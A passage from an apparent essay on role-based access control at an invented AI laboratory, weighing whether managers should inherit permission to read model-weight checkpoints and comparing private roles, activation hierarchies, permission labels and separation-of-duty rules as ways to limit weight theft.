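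O'Connor and Loomis did not estimate the monetary value of security, because the effects varied too much between firms. In arguing for roles, they cite a trader at the French bank Société Générale who used permissions left over from an earlier back-office job to create fictitious trades. The bank lost €4.9 billion ($7.2 billion), which is more than O'Connor and Loomis's estimate of the net benefit of roles to American organisations over 16 years. The trader's access came from a job change rather than a hierarchy, but the case still shows that one person with too much access can cost an organisation more than many hours of saved work are worth.

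### Coding leads, absences and emergencies

In addition to the administrative saving, a laboratory could argue for inheritance on the grounds that its senior staff sometimes do their juniors' work and that making them wait for access would slow down research.

Some research leads still write code, and one who spends two days a week on a training run may need to open a checkpoint to find out why the model has stopped improving. Inheritance gives her the permission without paperwork. Her work on the run is a good reason for her to have access. But if only 3 of the 12 leads work this way, inheritance also gives checkpoint-read to the other 9, to the 2 heads of research and to the Chief Technology Officer. An administrator could instead assign those 3 leads directly to the Pretraining Engineer role for as long as they do the work.

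A similar argument is that inheritance lets managers cover for absent staff. O'Connor and Loomis note that roles prevent bottlenecks, because anyone with the right role can take over the next part of a task when a particular person is unavailable. The laboratory already has this protection without inheritance, since 20 people are Pretraining Engineers and 6 are Storage Operators. A manager's inherited access helps only when everyone in a role is unavailable, which is more likely for the Storage Operators, perhaps during a holiday. Even then, the company could delegate the role to a substitute for a few days, as Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu recommended for temporary needs.

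Emergencies are a stronger reason for inherited access, because an hour's delay can be expensive. Suppose a training run costs $78 million and lasts 90 days. Each idle hour then wastes about $36,000. If inherited access prevented one idle hour a month, it would save about $433,000 a year. Counting only the cost of training, that saving would justify the extra access as long as the access raised the yearly chance of losing the model by less than about 0.6 percentage points. The laboratory should accept less risk than that, since a theft could do far more damage than the cost of training a replacement.

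These numbers are made up, apart from the training cost, but they show that the argument depends on inherited access shortening the delay, which it often would not do. An engineer who restarts a failed run needs permission only to launch the job, because the training software can load the checkpoint itself. A manager who suspects a theft needs to suspend accounts and disconnect storage, neither of which requires reading the weights. Examining a damaged file does require checkpoint-read, but the company could keep one of the 26 people who already have it on call.

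Advocates of open research would say that restricting access can make a laboratory miss discoveries as well as lose time. Researchers can't always predict which result will matter to them, and a lead who can look at any team's model may notice that two teams are investigating the same fault. But inheritance is poorly suited to this, because in the general hierarchy it gives checkpoint-read to 20 people in senior roles and to none of the 300 Research Staff or 40 Evaluation Researchers, who would presumably do most of the exploring. Many of them could also learn what they need through inference access. OpenAI told Reuters that its shared code repository does not contain the model weights, so it seems to treat openness about code and access to weights as separate questions.

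The best security argument for inheritance is that it gives senior staff less reason to get around access controls. O'Connor and Loomis warn that strict least privilege may cost too much in practice, and that people with too few permissions will look for a way past the controls, such as using a colleague's account. If a lead opens a checkpoint with an engineer's account, the log names the engineer, whereas with inherited access it would at least name the lead.

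O'Connor and Loomis do not measure how often this happens. They estimate that employees are only 58 per cent as productive as usual while they wait for their permissions, but this describes people who have just joined or changed jobs and may lack many ordinary tools. A lead who lacks only checkpoint-read would lose much less. A company could also reduce the temptation to borrow an account by answering access requests faster.

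### What inheriting checkpoint-read saves

There is a good case for inheriting the 50 routine permissions, because six roles need all of them. Checkpoint-read, by contrast, is a single permission that four roles have only by inheritance in the general hierarchy: Research Lead, Head of Research, Chief Technology Officer and Infrastructure Manager. If the laboratory wanted all four to keep it, an administrator could assign it directly with four entries. That number need not grow as engineers save more checkpoints, because one permission can cover many files.

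The laboratory can also let its research leads inherit routine permissions without inheriting checkpoint-read. If the administrator deletes the link from Research Lead to Pretraining Engineer, the leads and the people above them still inherit all 50 routine permissions through Evaluation Researcher, and the number of people with checkpoint-read falls from 46 to 31.

Without the link, the leads would lose whatever else belongs only to Pretraining Engineer, such as the ability to follow a training run's progress. If the leads need many such permissions, deleting the link creates work for the administrator. That is a reason to keep the link, but it comes from the harmless permissions that pass through it.

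## The case that supervision should not confer access

Making Research Lead senior to Pretraining Engineer in a role hierarchy gives the lead the engineers' permissions, as if directing their work included doing it. Jonathan Moffett, a computer scientist at the University of York, questioned this assumption soon after role hierarchies became popular. *Control Principles and Role Hierarchies* (Moffett, 1998) compared upward inheritance of permissions with the control principles of large organisations and concluded that the two may conflict. *The Uses of Role Hierarchies in Access Control* (Moffett and Lupu, 1999) developed the argument and looked for cases in which inheritance would still be acceptable.

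### Specialists, tasks and managers

Moffett and Lupu distinguish three hierarchies that an administrator might turn into links between roles, based on generalisation, activity and supervision.

In a generalisation hierarchy, one role is a special case of another. A primary care physician is a physician, and a physician is a health care provider. The more specialised role is the senior one, and it makes sense for it to inherit the permissions of the more general role, because a primary care physician needs to do whatever every physician needs to do. Some roles may have no direct members. In Moffett and Lupu's example, nobody is simply a Physician, and the role exists only to hold the permissions that primary care physicians and specialists share.

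In the invented laboratory, Pretraining Engineers are research employees, so it is reasonable for them to inherit the 50 routine permissions of Research Staff. But a Research Lead need not be a Pretraining Engineer, since some of the 12 leads may direct evaluation teams and never have trained a large model.

An activity hierarchy divides work into parts. In Moffett and Lupu's example company, financial control includes financial accounting, which includes accounts payable, which includes preparing the accounts and approving them. Higher roles are responsible for more activities but can delegate them. The Finance Director, for example, is responsible for the accounts but does not prepare them. If the director's role inherited every permission below it, one person could both prepare and approve the same accounts. Companies commonly forbid this to prevent fraud.

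A training run is part of the research programme a lead is responsible for, so Research Lead ranks above Pretraining Engineer in the laboratory's activity hierarchy. This means she must make sure someone looks after the checkpoints, but it does not imply that she does so herself. Activities also cross reporting lines. The Storage Operators who move her team's checkpoints are doing part of her programme's work, although they report to an Infrastructure Manager.

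The supervision hierarchy is the organisation chart. Moffett and Lupu call it a hierarchy of positions, meaning named posts with one occupant each. The duty to supervise comes with the post, but the company can reassign the post's other activities. Suppose the laboratory moved all pretraining work to a different team. The original team's lead would still supervise the same people, but neither she nor they would have a reason to open a checkpoint any more.

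A later formal model, in Schaad and Moffett's *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles* (2002), has one relation for links between roles and another for who supervises whom. An administrator using such a model could record that a lead supervises 20 engineers without giving her any of their permissions.

### What a manager gives up by delegating

Moffett and Lupu base their case for separating supervision from access mainly on how delegation works. No one can do all the work of a large organisation, so managers delegate some of it to other people and give them full authority to do it. The manager gives up the immediate power to do that work but can revoke the delegation, and usually remains accountable if something goes badly wrong. Moffett and Lupu argue that a manager who could do the work satisfactorily would have no reason to delegate it, and that managers should check it afterwards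 through supervision and review.

They turn this into rules that a computer could enforce. Suppose a Research Lead starts with a set of permissions, R1, which covers planning a training run, launching it, reading its checkpoints and reviewing the results. She delegates a subset, R2, consisting of launching the run and reading its checkpoints, to an engineer. The rules have the following effects:

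- The engineer now has R2, and can delegate it further only if the lead chose to allow that.
- The lead now has R1 − R2, which leaves planning and reviewing, as well as permission to revoke the delegation.
- Until she revokes it, the lead can neither use R2 nor delegate it to anyone else.

Under inheritance, by contrast, the lead would have all of R1 regardless of how much of it the engineer also had, because inheritance copies a permission up the organisation instead of moving it down as delegation does.

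The rule against delegating twice doesn't quite fit a laboratory where 20 engineers share one permission. To apply it, an administrator would have to treat each engineer's run as a separate activity, or let the lead delegate to the whole role at once.

A dishonest lead could still revoke the delegation, take back checkpoint-read and copy the model. But the engineer would lose access and probably ask why. With inherited access, the lead could copy the model while the engineer kept working.

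A manager without access to the work itself needs another way to judge it. Moffett and Lupu describe supervision as monitoring, appraising, advising, praising and admonishing people, none of which an access control system can handle. Review, by contrast, concerns particular activities after they happen, and a system can control it if it is part of a computerised process. In Schaad and Moffett's model, delegating a duty creates a second duty to review the first, which the reviewer fulfils by examining the evidence that the work produced. For a training run, this evidence would be the run's log, the model's test scores and the record of who opened each checkpoint. A lead can have permission to see all of these without the checkpoint-read permission.

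### Whether delegating means giving up

An advocate of inheritance could object that Moffett and Lupu defined delegation to suit their conclusion. Goh and Baldwin of Hewlett Packard Laboratories used the word differently in *Towards a more Complete Model of Role*, presented at the same workshop as Moffett's 1998 paper. They say that someone who delegates a role keeps its capabilities, while someone who transfers a role loses them. By their definitions, Moffett and Lupu's managers transfer their permissions, with a right to take them back.

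The objection is fair in that managers often keep the power to do what they have asked others to do. The better argument for giving up that power is that doing so keeps review independent. If a lead can replace a checkpoint herself and then reviews how her engineers handled the run, she may be reviewing her own work.

Goh and Baldwin use "subsidiarity" for the principle that the appropriate person should do a task, whatever that person's place in the organisation. In their example of a software project, the project manager should not change code, and probably is not qualified to. They also say that hierarchies in which inheritance works neatly are surprisingly uncommon in real organisations, and that the hierarchies they encountered needed many exclusions.

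Matrix management adds a complication for research laboratories. One specialist may have a line manager who decides her salary, another manager who runs her project and a third who handles technical questions. If supervision conferred access, all three could acquire her permissions, even though the manager who sets her salary has no need to open her files.

Goh and Baldwin still expect a supervising engineer to read the team's code, designs and test results, and to ask the team to make any changes. Checkpoint-read is also a permission to read, so their example might seem to support giving it to a Research Lead.

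I don't think it does, because code and weights differ in what a reader can learn from them. 

An experienced engineer can judge a program by reading it but can learn almost nothing from reading a checkpoint, which is a very long list of numbers. A lead judges a model by its test results and by using it, and neither requires her to have the file. Reading the run's log and the evaluation reports is the equivalent of reading the team's code.

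### A different use for the organisation chart

Moffett and Lupu think the supervision hierarchy is more useful for controlling who may change access than for deciding who has it. Under one of their schemes, a manager can delegate only to her direct reports. A Research Lead could then give checkpoint-read to an engineer on her team but not to a friend in another department.

They also mention schemes in which a security administrator can grant a permission without being able to use it. A laboratory could similarly let its leads decide who joins the Pretraining Engineer role but bar them from joining it. The leads would then control access to the weights but could not open a checkpoint. A dishonest lead could still reach the weights, but only by adding an accomplice to the role, and the system would record the assignment.

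These controls matter because a list of current permissions does not show how people got them. Suppose the AuthorizedUsers function returns 21 people for Pretraining Engineer instead of 20. The extra person may be a new recruit or someone a lead added without authority. Moffett and Lupu observe that inspecting a system's new state may reveal that a change was illegitimate but can never confirm that it was legitimate.

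### Completed documents, absences and hands-on leaders

Moffett and Lupu accept that a company might, as a general policy, let managers read any document their subordinates can read. Their one worry is that a manager might copy a draft before its author has finished it, so they suggest that managers inherit read access only once a document has the status "Completed".

Applied literally to checkpoints, this rule would protect the wrong files, because the finished model is the version most worth stealing. In the invented laboratory, 46 people could read the finished model, while 26 could read the checkpoints of a model still in training. The rule would at least keep managers away from early checkpoints, including those saved before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests. But it is better suited to documents that managers read for their content, such as the report on a finished model's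 test results.

Staff absence is another reason to let superiors inherit their subordinates' access. If someone falls ill without warning, a colleague may have to use a password left in an envelope in the absentee's desk, and afterwards nobody can tell which of them did what. Moffett and Lupu prefer to let the absentee's immediate superior inherit the necessary access, limited to one level of the hierarchy. They admit that this breaches the principle of supervision, because the superior is doing the subordinate's job. They propose that an independent person or a more senior manager review the emergency action afterwards.

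One-level inheritance would give checkpoint-read to the 12 Research Leads and the 5 Infrastructure Managers, bringing the total to 43 people, only 3 fewer than under the general hierarchy. The laboratory also needs back-up less than a company where one clerk handles the accounts, because several people already hold each role that carries checkpoint-read.

If the laboratory wanted managers as back-ups anyway, it could limit when their access works. Goh and Baldwin give the example of an auditor who can read every document in a project, but only during an audit. A manager's access to checkpoints could similarly work only when the system has recorded that the usual staff are unavailable.

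Moffett and Lupu say that inheritance through the supervision hierarchy may be appropriate in what they call expert-led organisations, where the boss is very proactive and not constrained by control principles. Of their exceptions, this one seems closest to an AI laboratory. Some heads of research are presumably experts of this kind, who join in the technical work and would find it absurd to ask permission to open their own model.

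However, Moffett and Lupu contrast these organisations with established bureaucracies that deal in valuable assets such as money. A frontier laboratory has features of both. Its leaders may work like the head of a small research group, but its checkpoints are worth a great deal to a thief. A laboratory that adopts RAND's security levels has accepted control principles, so it no longer qualifies for the exception.

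In a doctoral thesis also titled *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles*, Schaad (2003) goes further than the earlier paper and claims that internal control systems rely on common principles in every type of organisation. If so, there would be little room for an exception for expert-led organisations. But Schaad tests the framework on a major European bank, where such principles are uncontroversial, and Schaad and Moffett claim in the earlier paper only that the principles are common to many organisations.

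Even if the exception applies, it covers a leader who does the work. Goh and Baldwin allow for this too, since a supervising engineer who is also a working software engineer would have both sets of capabilities. A Head of Research who regularly debugs training runs could therefore hold Pretraining Engineer as a second role, like the leads who still write code. Inheritance would give the same access to every later Head of Research, whether or not they debugged runs.

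Moffett and Lupu themselves call these uses of inheritance "rather unimportant". Reading documents and covering for absences both need special conditions, so they doubt that either is worth the extra complexity of an inheritance mechanism. They mention private roles, which have no seniors, as a way to stop unwanted inheritance, but regard them as a further complication.

### Reading a file and taking it

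Applying their argument to model weights raises a more serious difficulty. Their control principles protect the integrity of commercial transactions, for example by preventing a clerk from making a fraudulent payment. They state that these principles do not apply to confidentiality, so they are willing to let managers read their subordinates' documents. Someone who steals a model's weights breaches confidentiality but need not alter anything.

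Under Moffett and Lupu's account of delegation, a lead therefore has good reason not to overwrite or release a model she has told others to look after, but no direct reason not to read it. A laboratory could follow their principles and still let all 46 people open its checkpoints.

The origins of the principles help to explain this gap. Moffett and Lupu rely on their own experience of large organisations rather than on a survey, and they say auditors there enforce such rules. Moffett's University of Oxford staff profile, *Jonathan Moffett*, lists an accountancy qualification and a post as a computer systems adviser at the oil company Exxon. Someone with that background would naturally think first about false entries and improper payments.

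In other ways, the difference between integrity and confidentiality strengthens the case against inheritance. Review after the event works best when the company can undo the damage. It may be able to recover a fraudulent payment, and it can restore a damaged checkpoint from another copy, but it cannot recall a stolen one. Moffett and Lupu's safeguard of reviewing a manager's emergency access afterwards would therefore come too late.

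The number of readers also matters more for model weights than for a ledger, where an extra manager adds little danger. Each extra person with checkpoint-read could steal the model or have their account taken over by someone who will. In the earlier example of an idle training run, inherited access was worth having only if it raised the yearly chance of losing the model by less than about 0.6 percentage points. Divided among the 20 people who have checkpoint-read only by inheritance, that is about 0.03 percentage points each. The laboratory probably could not be that confident about all 20 people and their accounts.

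The auditors' principles may also apply to weights more directly than Moffett and Lupu's distinction suggests. ISACA's *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, guidance from a professional association for IT auditors, explains that no one's normal duties should allow them both to commit a fraud and to conceal it. It therefore separates authorising transactions, recording them and having custody of the assets, and cites checking other people's work as another duty that may be incompatible with the rest.

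Reading a checkpoint in usable form gives the reader a copy of the model. Permission to read one is therefore closer to custody of a company's money than to permission to read its accounts. Theft of a model is also easier to hide than theft of cash, because the original file remains and the only evidence is in the access log.

This argument applies to managers who also approve access or check the logs. In the invented laboratory, an Infrastructure Manager who checks the Storage Operators' logs could use inherited checkpoint-read to copy a model and then approve the record of his own access. The argument does not apply to a Research Lead who has no part in approving or checking access, since Security Reviewers approve the requests. The objection to her access would be that she does not need it and that it adds to the number of people who could lose the model.

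## Keeping the hierarchy but blocking some inheritance

Moffett and Lupu thought private roles further complicated a mechanism they already doubted. But the invented laboratory needs to withhold only one kind of access, and its research leads have good uses for many of the engineers' other permissions, such as following a training run's progress. It could keep its hierarchy and block only the inheritance of checkpoint-read.

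Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a role hierarchy while blocking some inheritance. Some of these methods reduce the number of people who can read a checkpoint. Others leave that number at 46 but require some of those people to take an extra step first.

### Private roles

A private role has no senior, so nobody can inherit its permissions. Sandhu and three co-authors used the idea in their 1996 model of role-based access control. In *Role-Based Access Control*, a 1997 overview of the field, Sandhu explains it with a software project in which a Project Supervisor role inherits from Test Engineer and Programmer. The test engineers want to withhold some permissions from the supervisor, perhaps because they cover unfinished work. An administrator creates a new role above Test Engineer, gives it no senior, and moves the private permissions and the test engineers into it. The engineers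 can still do everything they could before, but the supervisor inherits from Test Engineer only the permissions that remain there.

The laboratory's administrator could do the same in three steps:

1. Create a Private Pretraining Engineer role, senior to Pretraining Engineer and with no senior of its own.
2. Move checkpoint-read from Pretraining Engineer to the new role.
3. Move the 20 engineers to the new role.

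The 12 leads, the 2 heads of research and the Chief Technology Officer then lose checkpoint-read, and the number of people with the permission falls from 46 to 31. Deleting the link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer had the same effect, but the leads also lost every other permission that belongs only to the engineers. They keep those permissions with a private role.

The remaining 31 people include 11 on the infrastructure side, where the 5 Infrastructure Managers still inherit the access of the 6 Storage Operators. A second private role, above Storage Operator, would reduce the total to 26.

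Each private role adds one role and one link for the administrator to maintain, since the permission and the user assignments simply move to it. Private roles make access easier to review. AssignedUsers and AuthorizedUsers return the same 20 people for Private Pretraining Engineer, so an administrator who forgets about inheritance still gets the right answer.

Some systems instead let an administrator block the inheritance of particular permissions and leave the roles as they are. Sandhu prefers private roles because the hierarchy no longer shows accurately who has which permission once some inheritance is blocked, and an administrator would also have to check a separate list of exceptions.

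### Keeping a private role private

The definition of a private role doesn't prevent an administrator from later linking another role above it. Sandhu's model allows constraints on the hierarchy, including a limit on how many senior roles a role may have. The laboratory could set that limit to zero for its private roles, which would matter most if several administrators could change the hierarchy.

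Sandhu also suggests limiting the original role to zero members, so that administrators have to put test engineers in the private one. This works only if the limit counts direct assignments alone, and Sandhu leaves open whether such limits should also count inherited membership. In *A Revised Model for Role-Based Access Control*, a report for NIST, Jansen (1998) counts inherited membership and requires a senior role's limit to be no higher than the limit of any role it inherits from. Under Jansen's rules, a limit of zero on Pretraining Engineer would mean that nobody could be a Private Pretraining Engineer, Research Lead, Head of Research or Chief Technology Officer.

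The laboratory does not need this limit. If an administrator assigns a new engineer to the original role by mistake, the engineer cannot read checkpoints and will presumably ask why. The laboratory might also leave some engineers in that role on purpose.

A more serious mistake would be to move checkpoint-read but leave an equivalent permission behind. For example, if Pretraining Engineer keeps permission to use a tool that returns single weights, the leads inherit another way to get the whole model. Sandhu's 1997 overview explains that if two permissions allow the same operation, the system cannot effectively enforce limits or exclusion rules that apply to only one of them.

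Private roles are more cumbersome when a whole team needs its own permissions. Sandhu describes a subproject with a supervisor role, two task roles and a common role beneath them. Its members want to share some permissions that the supervisor of the wider project does not inherit. The administrator copies all four roles, making eight, and assigns the private permissions and the staff to the copies.

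If the laboratory did this for a confidential training project, the copy of Research Lead would inherit from the copy of Pretraining Engineer, so the project's lead would have checkpoint-read. The arrangement would keep out only the people above her. To keep her out as well, the administrator would need a private role within the private structure.

### Separating activation from use

In an ordinary role hierarchy, members of a senior role can use the permissions of its junior roles (permission inheritance) and activate those roles (user inheritance). Sandhu (1998), in *Role Activation Hierarchies*, argues that administrators sometimes need a separate hierarchy for each kind of inheritance.

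In the paper's example, which resembles the shop in Ferraiolo and colleagues' draft, managers may also serve as cashiers, but not at the same time. If Manager is senior to Cashier in an ordinary hierarchy, managers can use both sets of permissions at once. If the roles aren't linked, an administrator has to enrol every manager as a cashier. Sandhu therefore links them only in the activation hierarchy, so a manager can switch to Cashier but doesn't have a cashier's permissions while working as a manager.

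Formally, the activation hierarchy includes every link in the usage hierarchy and may add others. Let r′ ≥ r mean, as before, that r′ can use the permissions of r, and let r′ ⊒ r mean that members of r′ can activate r. Two rules then apply to a session:

roles a user u may activate = { r | r′ ⊒ r and (u, r′) ∈ UA }

permissions of the session = { p | r is active, r ≥ r″ and (p, r″) ∈ PA }

The activation hierarchy appears only in the upper formula. A link that exists only in that hierarchy lets someone activate a role but gives them none of its permissions until they do.

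The laboratory could combine this with its private role. Research Lead would stay senior to Pretraining Engineer in both hierarchies, and the administrator would add an activation-only link from Research Lead to Private Pretraining Engineer. A lead could then follow training runs under her own role but would have to activate the private role to open a checkpoint.

However, the link lets all 12 leads and the people above them regain access to the weights, so the total returns to 46. The system can log the extra step, but a dishonest lead can still take it, as with user inheritance.

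Sandhu got the idea by comparing roles with an older, military style of access control, in which every user and every file has a security label. Someone with top-secret clearance can sign in at the unclassified level for ordinary work, so a Trojan horse (a harmful program that appears useful) running in that session cannot read top-secret files. Sandhu remarks that this older approach focused much more on Trojan horses, while role-based access control focused mainly on users' authority.

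An activation-only link has the same advantage against malicious software on a lead's computer. But an attacker who controls her whole account can activate the role too, unless activation requires something the attacker does not have.

### Three kinds of link

In Sandhu's scheme, anyone who inherits a junior role's permissions can also activate that role. *Temporal Hierarchies and Inheritance Semantics for GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2002) makes the two independent, which gives an administrator three kinds of link between roles. With an inheritance-only link, members of the senior role inherit the junior role's permissions but cannot activate it. With an activation-only link, they can activate the junior role but do not inherit its permissions. A combined link allows both.

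A hierarchy can mix these links, and the result depends on their order. Suppose the laboratory has no private roles and uses combined links on the infrastructure side. The table shows the results of using different links on the research side. The "links above Research Lead" are the one from Research Lead to Head of Research and the one from Head of Research to Chief Technology Officer.

| Link from Research Lead to Pretraining Engineer | Links above Research Lead | How leads read a checkpoint | How the heads and the Chief Technology Officer do so | People with access |
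|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance only | Inheritance only | With their own role | With their own roles | 46 |
| Inheritance only | Activation only | With their own role | By activating Research Lead | 46 |
| Activation only | Activation only | By activating Pretraining Engineer | By activating Pretraining Engineer | 46 |
| Activation only | Inheritance only | By activating Pretraining Engineer | They cannot | 43 |

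In the bottom row, a Head of Research inherits Research Lead's permissions. Research Lead inherits none from Pretraining Engineer, because the link between them allows only activation. The head cannot get around this by activating Research Lead, because the link between those two roles allows only inheritance. In the row that swaps the two kinds of link, the heads have access again.

This is hard to see from a diagram, even with a chain of four roles. In *Formal Foundations for Hybrid Hierarchies in GTRBAC*, Joshi, Bertino and Ghafoor (2006) say it may not be easy to work out which roles a user can activate together in a mixed hierarchy. They provide a method for calculating these combinations, and rules for deriving the relation between any two roles with no direct link. They also warn that deleting a role from the middle of a mixed hierarchy can destroy relations the administrator meant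 to keep, and offer procedures to prevent this.

A company with hundreds of roles would need software to do all this reliably. Li and colleagues note that several hierarchies make the model more flexible but also more complicated, and they limit their analysis of the ANSI standard to one hierarchy. For a laboratory that wants to withhold a single permission, a private role is clearer and requires less calculation.

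Joshi and colleagues' model, Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control (GTRBAC), also has time controls, which private roles lack. In their hospital example, a trainee nurse's role becomes available ten minutes after a particular senior nurse starts work in the system, and stays available for two hours. According to the 2006 paper, administrators can switch links between roles on and off in the same way.

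The laboratory could use this to let managers stand in for absent staff. An activation-only link from Research Lead to Private Pretraining Engineer might work for two hours after the on-call engineer fails to respond to an alarm. At other times, 31 people could read a checkpoint. A lead who copied a model during those two hours would still have the copy afterward.

### Labelling the permission

An administrator can also attach the limit to the permission and leave the roles and links unchanged. *On Permissions, Inheritance and Role Hierarchies* (Crampton, 2003) proposes making every permission "up", "down" or "neutral". An up permission is available to the role that holds it and to all its seniors, as in an ordinary hierarchy. A down permission is available to the role and all its juniors, and a neutral permission only to the role itself.

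Crampton calls the roles to which a permission is available that permission's effective roles. The system grants a request if the user has activated at least one of them.

If the laboratory labels checkpoint-read as neutral, the permission's effective roles are Pretraining Engineer and Storage Operator, the two roles that hold it directly. The system would refuse to open a checkpoint for a lead who had activated only Research Lead. But Crampton keeps the usual rule that people may activate any role junior to their own, so the lead can activate Pretraining Engineer and open the file. The number of people who can read a checkpoint therefore stays at 46 rather than falling to 26.

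A neutral label thus has much the same effect as an activation-only link, but it applies to one permission at a time. The leads can still use the engineers' other permissions under their own role, and the administrator doesn't have to create a private role. To keep the leads out altogether, the laboratory would also have to stop them from activating Pretraining Engineer, for example with Joshi and colleagues' inheritance-only link. Research Lead would then inherit the up permissions but not checkpoint-read, and the total would be 31. This would need a product that supports both permission labels and this kind of link.

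Crampton's paper includes down permissions so that roles can reproduce the military rules, which let people with low clearance write to files they cannot read. If Research Staff sits beneath both research roles so that they can inherit its 50 routine permissions, a down label on checkpoint-read would let everyone who can activate Research Staff read a checkpoint. Counting the Storage Operators and Infrastructure Managers, 386 of the laboratory's 434 people could then read one.

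The system could prevent this mistake by setting the label automatically. Crampton suggests that the label could depend on the type of access, so any permission to read a checkpoint might be labelled neutral without an administrator having to remember to do it.

Another safeguard concerns permissions of different strengths on the same object. For example, permission to see a checkpoint's name and size is weaker than permission to see those and read the file. Crampton requires the stronger permission to be neutral or have the same label as the weaker one. The laboratory could therefore let the weaker permission pass up to its managers and keep the stronger one neutral, but not the reverse. A further rule catches redundant assignments by requiring the weaker permission to reach at least one role that the stronger one does not.

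Sandhu's objection to blocked inheritance also applies here, because a diagram of roles and links doesn't show the labels. An administrator who wants to know what Research Lead can do must check the label of each permission beneath it.

### Roles that nobody may combine

Private roles protect a permission that is dangerous by itself, but sometimes the danger comes from combining two permissions. Suppose a Security Reviewer must approve any request to copy a checkpoint to another system. Someone who could both read checkpoints and approve requests could approve their own request without anyone else reviewing it.

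Separation of duty rules deal with this by making two roles mutually exclusive. Under a static rule, nobody may be an authorised user of both. Under a dynamic rule, a person may be authorised for both but may not activate both in the same session. The ANSI standard also allows rules for larger sets of roles, such as a rule that nobody may have more than two of five.

A static rule between Pretraining Engineer and Security Reviewer requires that:

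authorised users of Pretraining Engineer ∩ authorised users of Security Reviewer = ∅

In the general hierarchy, none of the 15 reviewers is among the 35 authorised users of Pretraining Engineer. The laboratory therefore already satisfies this rule, and declaring it changes nobody's access. The rule matters when someone wants to add a link.

The Chief Technology Officer directs all technical work, including security, so an administrator might want to finish copying the organisation chart. This would make Security Manager senior to Security Reviewer, and Chief Technology Officer senior to Security Manager. The conflict follows directly from the definition of authorised users:

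1. Chief Technology Officer is senior to Pretraining Engineer, so anyone assigned to it is an authorised user of Pretraining Engineer.
2. It would also be senior to Security Reviewer, so the same person would be an authorised user of Security Reviewer.
3. That person would be in both sets, but the rule requires the sets to have no members in common.

The argument works for any two exclusive roles. Anyone assigned to a role senior to both would be an authorised user of both, so no one can be assigned to that senior role. A role at the top of the hierarchy would be senior to every pair, so a single static exclusion rule anywhere in the company would leave it without users.

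Kuhn (1997), in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, proves a similar result and concludes that a system with mutually exclusive roles cannot have a "root" role that contains all the others. However, the proof assumes that somebody has activated the root role. Crampton adds that the role may exist if it has no users, although there is little point in having such a role.

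The laboratory must therefore leave at least one of the two branches out of the Chief Technology Officer's role. If the officer inherits only from the research side, they can read checkpoints but cannot approve requests. If they inherit only from the security side, the number of people who can read a checkpoint falls by one, to 45. In both cases they still direct the staff in both branches, so the role hierarchy no longer matches the organisation chart.

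Sandhu's 1997 overview is more lenient. A project supervisor who inherits from two exclusive roles, Test Engineer and Programmer, breaks the rule, but Sandhu says this may be acceptable in some cases and that a general model should allow for both possibilities. That is reasonable for a software project, where the supervisor may have to do both jobs. But the laboratory's rule exists to prevent a Chief Technology Officer from being able to both read a model and approve copies of it.

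### How far an exclusion rule spreads

Senior roles inherit exclusions as well as permissions. Under Jansen's rules, if an administrator declares Pretraining Engineer and Security Reviewer exclusive, the roles that inherit from Pretraining Engineer (Research Lead, Head of Research and Chief Technology Officer) are also exclusive with Security Reviewer. If Security Manager is senior to Security Reviewer, all four research-side roles are exclusive with Security Manager too, so the system enforces eight exclusive pairs from one declaration.

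Exclusive roles may still inherit from the same junior role. Kuhn gives the example of a hospital where every role inherits basic permissions from an Employee role. In the laboratory, both Pretraining Engineer and Security Reviewer could inherit the routine permissions of Research Staff.

However, Kuhn proves that two roles can be mutually exclusive only if neither inherits from the other. If the laboratory wanted to guarantee that no lead ever had the engineers' access by declaring Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer exclusive, it would have to remove the inheritance link between them.

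A private role removes this obstacle because no role is senior to it. Research Lead and Private Pretraining Engineer both inherit from Pretraining Engineer, but neither inherits from the other, and they have no common senior. Sandhu uses this arrangement in the software project to make the project supervisor exclusive with both private roles.

The rule would help when the laboratory promotes an engineer to Research Lead. The system would refuse the assignment until an administrator removed him from the private role, so he could not keep his old access through an oversight. But the rule would also deny the three leads who still write code the access they need. The laboratory could use a dynamic rule for them, which would let them hold both roles but not activate both in one session.

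### Access through a role outside the rule

An exclusion rule covers only the roles it names and their seniors. Kuhn gives an example with two exclusive roles, P and Q, where Q has two permissions. If role R has one of those permissions and role S has the other, a user in P can also join R and S and get both.

In the laboratory, one extra role is enough to get around the rule separating Pretraining Engineer from Security Reviewer. Storage Operator has checkpoint-read, and the rule doesn't mention that role. An administrator could assign one person to both Storage Operator and Security Reviewer, and that person could then read a checkpoint and approve a request to copy it.

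Under a safety rule in Jansen's report, a user whose role is exclusive with another role may not join any third role that has all of the other role's permissions. This does not help the laboratory, because Storage Operator has the one permission that matters but lacks the engineers' training tools, so the rule does not apply to it.

Kuhn shows that a static rule is enough if no permission of an exclusive role is assigned to any other role. The laboratory does not meet this condition, because it assigns checkpoint-read to two roles. Kuhn suggests giving each sensitive permission its own role, from which other roles can inherit. If Pretraining Engineer and Storage Operator both inherited checkpoint-read from one such role, a static rule between that role and Security Reviewer would cover everyone who could read a checkpoint.

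Jansen's more direct solution is to declare the permissions themselves exclusive. The laboratory could then rule that nobody may have both checkpoint-read and permission to approve requests, whichever roles provide them. An administrator who later gave checkpoint-read to another role would not have to update a list of exclusive roles.

None of these rules works if one person has two accounts. Sandhu points out that exclusion depends on each user identity corresponding to one person. If the Chief Technology Officer had one account for research and another for security, the system would treat the accounts as two people and find no conflict.

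### When a dynamic rule does not trigger

Kuhn sees a use for dynamic rules in organisations that cannot divide permissions rigidly among their employees. For example, a small security team might have to borrow an engineer as a reviewer. The laboratory could then authorise the engineer for both roles, as long as they did not activate both in one session. Under Kuhn's definitions, a Chief Technology Officer role senior to both could exist, but nobody could activate it.

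Kuhn's result depends on the model's assumption that activating a senior role also activates its junior roles. Activating Chief Technology Officer would therefore activate both Pretraining Engineer and Security Reviewer, which the rule forbids.

The ANSI standard doesn't settle this point, and Li and colleagues found that a dynamic rule can fail as a result. If a senior role can use its juniors' permissions without activating them, the events in the laboratory are as follows:

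1. The Chief Technology Officer signs in and activates only the Chief Technology Officer role.
2. The system checks how many of the two exclusive roles are active. The answer is none, so it allows the session.
3. The officer reads a checkpoint with the permission inherited from Pretraining Engineer, and approves a request to copy it with the permission inherited from Security Reviewer.

The officer has combined the two permissions that the rule was supposed to keep apart, but the system reports no violation. Li and colleagues conclude from the standard's role-activation function that the check counts only roles a user has explicitly activated. In effect, the rule restricts people who hold the junior roles directly but not the people above them.

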